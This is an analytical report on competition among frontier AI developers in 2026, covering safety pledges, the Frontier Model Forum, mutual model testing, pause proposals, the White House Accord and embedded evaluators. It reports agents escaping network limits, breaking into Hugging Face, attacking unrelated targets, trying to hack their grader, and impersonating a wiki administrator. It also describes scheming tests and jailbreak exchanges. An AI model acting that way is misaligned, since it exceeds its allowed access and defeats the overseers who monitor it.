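The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some had made the pledges depend on what competitors do. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), this suggests that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than the companies' frameworks, which still require safeguards in most circumstances.

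The grades are expert opinions about companies' policies and conduct. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that they do not certify how safely any particular model performs. The institute publishes only averages, so readers can't tell whether the experts agreed. It is also a campaigning organisation, and several members of its panel have publicly warned about extinction. Small changes in score mean little, even when they change a grade. OpenAI's grade dropped when its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28.

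The Index is ambiguous evidence about the effects of competition. All nine companies have rivals, yet the best score is eight times the worst. The three American leaders scored highest, which fits the idea that companies further behind take more risks, but the leaders can also afford larger safety teams. Mistral scored lowest, although it is based in the EU, which regulates AI more strictly than the United States.

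### Restraint by single companies

AI companies have sometimes held models back despite competitive pressure. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months in 2019 because it feared misuse. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but kept it private, partly to avoid setting off a race. The race began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

The examples from 2026 involve much more money. In August, OpenAI paused some training of its newest models for two weeks after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. It also had early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. OpenAI later resumed part of the work but kept its largest planned training run on hold. *OpenAI pauses frontier model training for two weeks*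 (Liu, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, adds that the new monitoring would take about 20 percent of the computing power used by the work it covered.

OpenAI did this while investors were complaining that its revenue was growing too slowly. Its operating loss had risen to $12.3 billion in the second quarter. But Sam Altman still expected to release new models soon, and said the pause would affect later ones. Some observers quoted by Liu suspected the pause was marketing, or a convenient excuse for a training run that was going badly, and outsiders have no good way to tell whether they were right.

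OpenAI paused training again in September, its second pause in three months according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. *OpenAI again suspends training of its most advanced models* (Wu, 2026), citing Chinese state television, reports that on September 20 an agent in training bypassed its network restrictions and reached an external public chatbot. An automated monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and staff ended the run about two and a half hours after they stepped in. OpenAI considered this less serious than earlier incidents but still stopped training and evaluating its latest models, whereas a company that cared only about speed would probably have fixed the fault and continued.

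Altman also said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that restraint may also have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others. OpenAI may also have delayed going public because of disappointing revenue, so the decision is weaker evidence of caution than the pauses.

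Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. It said no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei, the company's CEO, calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up half of it. The company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. It has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety work can keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

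Anthropic did all this nine months after dropping its promise to pause, so the weaker promise did not lead directly to less cautious behaviour. But the company can now end its restraint whenever it likes. Competitors know this, so they have less reason to slow down in return.

### Competition and other causes

Some of the changes would probably have happened without competition. Companies have learned that certain tests were badly designed, and automated tests save time. Technical optimism can also make a company careless even when it has no competitors, because staff who believe a model is harmless see another month of tests as a waste.

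Staff departures also make a company less able to test well, but their effect is hard to separate from that of competition. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment, left in May 2024 and said that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* links his complaint to the later reports of shorter tests. If such people leave because products come first, competition may have driven them out.

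Competition has more effect on safety when the law is weak. In an interview carried by Magzter, Tegmark blames a lack of regulation for what he calls a race to the bottom. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic cited both "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation when it gave up its promise to pause. If the law had required every developer to stop at the same point, Anthropic could have kept its promise without falling behind its competitors.

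## What rival companies have shared, and what they have withheld

OpenAI and Anthropic have both made safety promises that depend on what their competitors do, but they often can't know what a competitor is doing unless it tells them. Rivals do share some information, mostly about outsiders who attack or copy their models.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum writes safety guidance, funds research and shares information among its members. To join, a company must be able to build or run frontier models, show a record of safety work and intend to contribute. xAI and the Chinese developers are not members.

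The Frontier Model Forum is a small organisation. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives its operating revenue as $2 million in the first year and $3 million in the second. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic alone takes in $3 million about every 23 minutes. The Forum's founding members and several philanthropists also created a $12 million fund for safety research, which awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. One grant paid for a 322-question test of how well a model can help with practical problems in virus research. Companies can share a test like this with little competitive harm, because it reveals nothing about how they built their models.

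The members' information-sharing agreement of March 2025 is voluntary and covers three subjects, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

- Vulnerabilities: flaws that let someone get round a model's safeguards, such as a new jailbreak or a way of corrupting its training data.
- Threats: attempts to steal or tamper with a model, including who is behind them and how they work.
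- Capabilities of concern: abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or acting without human control.

The companies had already tried this informally. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, for example, the Forum helped it alert researchers at the other companies.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security flaws and improved safety procedures. They also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for questions whose answers could help either a legitimate scientist or someone building a weapon. The Forum gave no count of the exchanges and no example of an attack that they prevented, so its own account is the only evidence that the arrangement works. It planned to try sharing with other frontier developers next. That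 would close a gap, since a jailbreak that all six members have fixed may still work on a non-member's model, such as Grok.

### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of their models' external safeguards, which would have blocked the tests. The results therefore describe models with weaker safeguards than the products customers used.

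OpenAI (2025) published its findings that August. The main ones were:

- Jailbreaks: OpenAI took 60 forbidden requests and disguised each in about 20 ways. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but when staff checked the answers by hand, they found that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automated grader.
- Invented facts: without access to the web, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions. o3 and o4-mini refused far less often, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.
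- Scheming: OpenAI put each model through 13 staged situations, 100 times each, in which it could break a promise or lie about its work. o3 and Sonnet 4 did so least. Overall, there was almost no difference between the two companies' models.

Anthropic found no serious misalignment in OpenAI's models, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). o3 behaved best, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

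In the exercise, the Claude models were most vulnerable to the simple trick of asking how people had done something harmful in the past. The same trick often worked on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so a company that finds a defence can help its rivals by sharing it. Anthropic's tests also covered behaviour outside OpenAI's usual priorities, such as whether a model would report wrongdoing.

The results are a poor basis for ranking the models, because OpenAI had developed many of its tests by looking for weaknesses in its own models, and another company's models may have different ones. The exercise also came too late to affect a launch, because every model in it was already on the market. OpenAI had released GPT-5 before it published the results, so the flaws it admitted were in products it had already improved on.

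The two companies came close to repeating the exercise. Early in 2026 they and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement, according to Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI and Anthropic in talks to stress-test each other*, which summarises a report by The Information. Each would have had access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data. The talks reached the contract stage before the companies dropped the idea, according to Ehsan (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*. Ehsan thinks the collapse reveals a trap that no voluntary safety agreement can escape. One failed contract is not enough to establish that, but it lends the claim some support, because the deal was modest and the two companies had already done the same thing once.

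### Catching customers who copy models

Companies have been quicker to work together against copying. A developer can train a new model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Developers often do this with their own models. In "adversarial distillation", someone queries a competitor's model on a huge scale, against its terms of use, to reproduce what it can do.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were using the Forum to share information about attempts to copy their models. A copier who spreads questions across thousands of accounts and several companies can look like an ordinary customer to each company. The companies have a better chance of noticing the pattern if they compare what they see.

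The safety argument for countering copying is that a copy may have much of the original's ability without its safeguards. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) reports that the American companies also present copying as a threat to national security. If the copier then publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), nobody can withdraw or repair it. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Amodei makes this point about all models with public weights.

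The commercial argument for stopping distillation is at least as strong as the security one. US officials estimate that unauthorised copying costs American AI companies billions of dollars a year in lost profits, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026). Stopping it might hurt customers, because the copies tend to be cheap. Axios reports a similar complaint about the campaign for closer scrutiny of open models. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say that rules meant for safety could entrench the largest companies. The security worry could still be justified, but cooperation against distillation is weak evidence of whether rivals would cooperate on safety when that reduces their sales, because stopping distillation protects their sales.

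### Accidents and common standards in 2026

The Forum's agreement deals mainly with outside attacks and with what models can do. It does not clearly cover a developer's own accidents, which became a more urgent subject in 2026, when AI agents escaped from tests at several companies. In a brief that May, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguished voluntary information sharing from incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority within a set time after something goes wrong. It also called for clearer frameworks and protections for companies that share.

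Companies have disclosed many accidents, but not always promptly. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. Some posed as one of the wiki's administrators. OpenAI seems to have known for many months before this became public in September. If its competitors did not know, they lost months in which they could have checked their own agents for the same behaviour.

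That month OpenAI said it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). The three companies want to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. It would be modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting accidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The companies had first wanted a body under federal oversight, but a draft executive order stalled. They had not said what the authority could do to a member that broke its rules.

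Li reports in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic push ahead with an AI safety body*, an article for Wallstreetcn, that people involved in the plan disagree about whether the authority should test models itself. The authority's first assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, and some people in the industry fear that the authority could become a barrier to these competitors. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, because companies and policymakers sometimes create organisations to answer public concern.

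### Why companies hold back

One reason is that safety methods often improve the product. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published a way to train AI on people's judgments of its behaviour. They meant it as safety research, but it later helped make ChatGPT useful enough to sell. In OpenAI's results from the joint tests, its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were also generally safer as well as more capable. A company that explains in detail how it made such a model safe may therefore have to reveal what made it more capable.

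OpenAI has cited competition as a reason for withholding information about its models. Its technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, gave no details of the model's size, data or training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". In September 2024 OpenAI hid the full reasoning of its o1 model from users, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Outside researchers use such reasoning to look for signs of deception, so hiding it also made safety research harder.

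Companies also have reason to fear that disclosing weaknesses will lose them customers or be used against them in court. When OpenAI and Anthropic published their joint tests, VentureBeat presented the results as a guide for businesses choosing between models. The Raines' lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on claims about how long the company tested GPT-4o, and a frank memo to a competitor could become evidence in a later lawsuit. Antonelli (2026), in *OpenAI e Anthropic querem controlar relatórios de segurança da IA*, reports that the two companies have discussed control over outside evaluators' safety reports, and that evaluators fear for their independence. These examples are good evidence that companies care how their weaknesses become public, but weaker evidence that the same fear stops them from confiding in each other.

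Free riding may also explain why companies withhold safety work. Suppose a safety tool costs $6 million to develop and is worth $2 million to each of six companies. Its total value to them would be $12 million, but a company that paid for it alone and gave it away would lose $4 million. Each therefore prefers to wait for another to pay. The Forum's small budget fits this explanation, and restricting the exchange to members is a common way to limit free riding. But the companies may prefer to spend their safety money on their own staff, and none has publicly given free riding as its reason for withholding something.

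Distrust between the two leaders is better documented. *WIRED* reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI's engineers had used Anthropic's coding tool in violation of its terms before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was normal in the industry. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests, and the companies published their joint results later that month, so the dispute did not end all cooperation. The promise in the 2026 draft agreement not to keep each other's data was presumably meant to limit what a tester could learn about a rival's model.

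Legal duties to investors are a weaker explanation for why companies withhold information. American law generally gives directors wide freedom to decide what serves a company in the long run, and Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives its board even more. A board could easily defend telling a competitor about a jailbreak, though it would have more trouble defending giving away a valuable training method. Investors probably influence companies more through the share price than through the law.

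American nuclear plant operators have overcome some of these problems. In 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, they founded an institute, which they have used ever since to share reports of equipment failures. Each knew that a disaster at one plant could lead to the closure of all the others. AI developers face some of the same danger, but the nuclear operators mostly sold electricity in separate regions, so they had few customers to lose to one another.

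### Is antitrust law the obstacle?

Companies often say they would cooperate more if they were sure antitrust law allowed it. In 2024, Anthropic asked the US government to clarify what safety coordination was lawful. The Forum's members and their lawyers spent a year defining what they could exchange. *ICLE Comments on DOJ/FTC Guidance on Business Collaborations*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, cites a March 2026 analysis suggesting that antitrust concerns may limit joint work on unreleased models. It adds that the companies sharing information about distillation were still unsure how much they could lawfully exchange. Legal doubt has therefore probably made cooperation slower and narrower.

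Uncertainty about competition law has not always prevented rival companies from cooperating. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models only months after US agencies had withdrawn their general guidance on cooperation between competitors. Companies also worked together against distillation, in which a rival copies a model by training its own on the model's outputs. They did so despite the legal doubts, at a time when copying was costing them money. Companies that can accept some legal risk to protect their profits could accept a similar risk to prevent accidents.

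Antitrust law also can't explain most of what companies keep to themselves, because it mainly restricts agreements between competitors. A developer can publish a safety method or an account of an accident without any such agreement. OpenAI, for example, did not need a competitor's consent to disclose what its agents had done to the wiki.

Some caution is warranted because the people who raise the problem often want looser rules. The Center, for example, wants the agencies to approve more kinds of cooperation in advance. It argues that the harm comes mostly from companies narrowing, delaying or abandoning projects, and Felstead thinks that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can deter them. Both points are plausible, but they make the obstacle hard to measure, because a company that never wanted to cooperate can give the same explanation as one whose lawyers stopped it. The worry is most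 credible for joint work on unreleased models and for common standards that might exclude competitors, and much less credible as a reason for silence about accidents.

### What companies share most and least

Companies share most where secrecy would earn them little.

| Information | What companies have shared | What they gain from secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks and attackers | Forum members exchange them | Little, since one attack can work on several companies' models |
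| Attempts to copy models | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exchange information | Almost nothing, since all three lose sales to copies |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | The Forum's fund has paid for several | Little |
| Flaws in released models | OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's once | Protection from unflattering comparisons |
| Accidents | Companies publish many, some of them months late | Protection from lawsuits and lost customers |
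| Unreleased models | Some outside testers have access, but rivals don't | A lead of several months |
| Training methods | Leading American developers publish few details | A lead that can outlast one model |
| Release dates | Companies have disclosed no exchange | Surprise |

Even government testers can't count on seeing unreleased models. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, both companies were reportedly going to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute in September 2026, the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one.

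Profit is not the only reason to withhold information. Keeping release dates secret also protects customers, because rivals who exchanged them could agree to launch later. Some safety information is itself dangerous. The Forum has proposed three levels of access to the results of biological tests: public, trusted experts only, and internal to the company. Companies have also shared research that profit might have led them to withhold. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers jointly published a paper on monitoring models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, which bears directly on how companies should train their models.

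The companies' secrecy is a bigger obstacle to an agreement to slow down AI development than to a shared list of jailbreaks. Such an agreement would require each company to know what the others were training and when they planned to release it, which is the information they guard most closely.

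## Agreements to pause or slow down, and the attempt of autumn 2026

An agreement to slow down would have to get round that secrecy, and verification is only one of the things the companies would have to settle. A working agreement needs five parts:

- Trigger: the event that starts the slowdown, such as a model failing a particular test.
- Obligation: the work that has to stop or slow down, and at which companies.
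- Verification: the way each company finds out whether the others are complying.
- Penalty: what a company loses if it cheats.
- Rule for resuming: what has to be true before the work starts again.

When one part of an agreement is weak, the other parts have to be stronger. In the two-firm game with D at 20, a firm gains 10.8 by cheating on a careful rival. A penalty slightly above that would deter it if cheating were always caught, but if the rival catches only one cheat in four, the penalty has to exceed 43.2. A vague trigger weakens an agreement in a different way, because every company will read it in its own favour and expect the others to do the same.

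### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, worked out an early design in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities, which is how this one comes to light.
2. The developer whose model failed pauses certain research and development.
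3. The other developers learn that someone has found a dangerous capability, and pause related work of their own.
4. Developers analyse the capability and put precautions in place.
5. They resume the paused work only once they reach set safety thresholds.

The third step is the important one. Under an ordinary safety framework, a company that finds a danger stops alone and loses ground to its competitors, so it has a reason not to look very hard. If everyone stops, the company loses much less by reporting a danger. But a company that is behind might then report a doubtful failure to hold up the leader, while the leader has a reason to test less rigorously to avoid a pause.

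Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in what makes a developer comply.

| Version | How it works | Why a developer would comply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Public pressure | A developer can keep a failure quiet |
| Contract | Developers agree with one another to pause under set conditions | The others can hold it to the agreement | Rivals are agreeing to limit their work |
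| Mutual auditor | One auditor tests several developers' models, and all of them pause if any model fails | The auditor knows who failed | Everything depends on the auditor's independence |
| Legal requirement | The law makes developers run tests and pause if they find a danger | Legal sanctions | It takes time to pass and stops at the border |

The mutual auditor best protects developers' secrets, because competitors need to learn only that a model failed, not how its developer built it. Alaga and Schuett thought coordinated pausing was promising but saw practical and legal obstacles, above all antitrust law.

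All four versions rely on tests that can detect a danger when it appears, and detecting danger has become harder since 2023. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Companies may therefore learn very little from a pass mark agreed a year earlier.

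### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI made a much bolder commitment in its 2018 charter. It worried that late-stage AGI development would become a race without time for precautions, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

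This conditional commitment addresses the right problem. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a leader with a rival close behind takes almost no precautions. If the rival joins the leader instead of chasing it, the leader can be more careful. The promise would also reassure competitors that the race need not become a sprint, whether they are behind OpenAI or ahead of it. But it leaves nearly every part of an agreement undecided.

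OpenAI itself would decide whether a competitor was careful enough, and the leading developers don't think highly of one another's safety work, as Amodei's memo about the Pentagon contract showed. OpenAI would also have to estimate a rival's chance of success within two years, which depends on unreleased models that rivals keep secret. The promise also assumes that one project is clearly ahead. It is unclear what OpenAI should do if two competitors are equally close, or if OpenAI is only a month behind.

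"Assisting" could mean anything from publishing safety research to handing over staff, chips and trained models. A company worth more than a trillion dollars would have trouble justifying the second kind of help to its investors, and antitrust authorities would want to examine it. The charter left the specifics to case-by-case agreements. It set no penalty for breaking the promise and gave no outsider the power to enforce it, so a competitor that relied on it would be taking a considerable risk.

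### Why the 2023 letter stopped no one

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. The signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all the key companies, and they wanted governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. No leading developer announced that it would comply. Musk signed the letter and introduced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

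The letter stated an obligation and a minimum duration but little else. It did not explain how to tell whether an unfinished model was more powerful than GPT-4, or how anyone would check compliance. Companies lost nothing by ignoring it, and any that complied had no assurance that the others would, since some of them were racing to catch up with GPT-4, which OpenAI had released only a week earlier.

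What developers would have given up by pausing doesn't fully explain the failure. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so the leader might have given up little by agreeing. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers also would not have known what to do with the time. He compares studying the models of 2023 to prevent later dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because those models could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception.

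He is probably right about alignment research, but the letter also called for using the time for shared safety protocols that independent experts would audit. That work did not need more capable models. In December 2026 the companies were still hiring the auditors and waiting for the standards.

### From June to September 2026

Anthropic said in June 2026 that it would slow down if other developers verifiably did the same. This is how a company should behave in an assurance game, but the offer alone doesn't make any company slow down. If every company makes it and none can verify what the others are doing, they can all continue at the same pace without breaking their word.

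Then in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Amodei cites the incident as one of his two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but he argues that a more capable swarm with the same aims could do catastrophic harm, and worries that within 6 to 12 months one might be able to take over the whole internet. That forecast is his own judgment, and he runs a company that sells such agents, so he may know more than outsiders but also has more at stake.

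His other reason is that AI progress has become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. He does not want development to stop. He wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. The essay, published on September 12, proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier developer admits a team of embedded evaluators. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and examines how the company trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares this to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.
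2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult, he says, and needs government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

He says the steps don't have to happen strictly in this order, but the second depends heavily on the first, because without evaluators a company can't tell whether its competitors are respecting a limit. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. It did not commit to the second, which no company can carry out alone.

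According to Berkowitz, Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that day that "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct but the details needed to be worked out.

The four rivals' public statements matter because they gave each company more reason to think that the others would prefer a slower race. In an assurance game, that belief can change what a company does. But the companies gave up nothing by making the statements, and the replies included no limit or date. Berkowitz noted that it was not yet clear whether the four agreed on what "slow" meant.

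David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had criticised the campaign against open models, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, people would know the plan was a bid for regulatory capture or an election stunt. This test of sincerity is only partly fair, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma may want a common limit and still lose by slowing down alone. But it is useful for the parts of the plan that a company can carry out by itself, such as admitting evaluators.

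### The White House Accord

Seventeen days after the essay, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, the chip maker. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

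1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including the risk that it breaks into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

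The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The Accord creates no new legal requirements, though it allows that governments may eventually turn the measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, self-policing and projecting optimism. Amodei signed the Accord but told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

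The Accord includes a form of verification, but none of its four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. A developer could double its speed and still satisfy all four, provided that its controls kept working. The Accord does extend a weaker version of Amodei's first step to companies that had not volunteered for it. It is weaker because an auditor can assess a company's controls in occasional visits, whereas an embedded evaluator has continuing access.

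According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the White House said on December 3 that all six companies had agreed to form their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors a month before the standards for the audits are settled. The deadlines are still an improvement on September, because outsiders can see whether a company has missed one.

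### Evaluators inside the companies

The argument for placing evaluators inside companies is strong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside testers used to see a model only when it was finished, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A dangerous model can also do harm while only its developer is using it, and the risk depends partly on the company's own monitoring, which a tester can't examine from outside. Apollo sells AI model testing and wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the Hugging Face incident supports it.

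Anthropic was the first to act. On October 15, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The company was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six METR employees have desks and equipment at Anthropic's offices, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

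Anthropic used that power within weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The terms of the assessment allowed METR to disclose the removal and tell readers which conclusions depended on the missing material. Anthropic said the redactions covered confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

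That is a respectable reason, and it shows a difficulty for any agreement on pace. Anthropic's competitors would need evidence that it is moving fast, and how, in order to trust it, but that evidence would also help them move faster, so they have to take METR's word instead.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR is a sufficient check. He argues that it has too few people, too many social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong ties to company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify it. More staff would help with the first problem, and an evaluator with no ties to the field might not understand what it was looking at. The lack of authority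 seems the most serious problem, because Anthropic can ask METR to leave, which a bank can't do with its supervisor.

OpenAI followed on November 16 by making agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of the employee-level access, like Anthropic's, that Altman promised on September 12. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the Accord and did not mention the earlier pledge. If Mowshowitz is right, the Accord gave OpenAI a lower standard to aim for. But OpenAI called this a first phase, so it may still do more.

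METR now works inside both leading American developers, in a role that resembles the mutual auditor in Alaga and Schuett's scheme. But neither company has agreed to stop if METR finds something alarming at the other, as their scheme would require. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions about development.

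### What else the companies did

Evaluators also depend on employees being candid with them. On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

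Outsiders can't determine who is right, and a company that admits evaluators still needs rules about confidential material. But the dismissals affect other employees whoever is right. The three wrote that they feared messages about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement. Someone at OpenAI who notices a problem now has to consider whether telling METR could get them fired, which weakens verification just as the company is inviting evaluators in.

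Companies hardly slowed their release of new products. On the day of the Accord, OpenAI unveiled a range of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, according to Basu. Google released four models in the seven weeks from about the time of the signing to November 18. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, titled its report on the fourth *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Another of the four, Gemini 4 Carbon, was at first limited to selected users. It scored nine points above its predecessor on the firm's index, so it was not just a repackaged old model.

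However, OpenAI's pauses in training and Anthropic's six-week delay were real sacrifices. The delay and OpenAI's September pause are better evidence of sincerity than anything the companies signed. Releases can also give a misleading picture of a company's current pace, because it may have trained the models it sells in November long before it decided to slow down. Nobody can tell from a list of launches whether Google's research has sped up.

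### How to measure the pace of AI

On November 22 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recommended that developers find out by comparing how well their models predict text (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 50 percent has a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so this model has a perplexity of 2. A lower loss or perplexity means better predictions.

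OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models, measured on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The sharp bend could be partly an artefact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) doubts this, but reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects it and that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

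Pachocki wants developers to adopt "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross a limit until methods for understanding and monitoring AI reached a stated milestone, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The proposal includes a trigger and a rule for resuming, two things the Accord lacks. He expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. At the 2026 rate, OpenAI's models would pass through a range that wide in about seven weeks, compared with eleven months at the earlier rate, so companies have little time to agree on a limit in advance.

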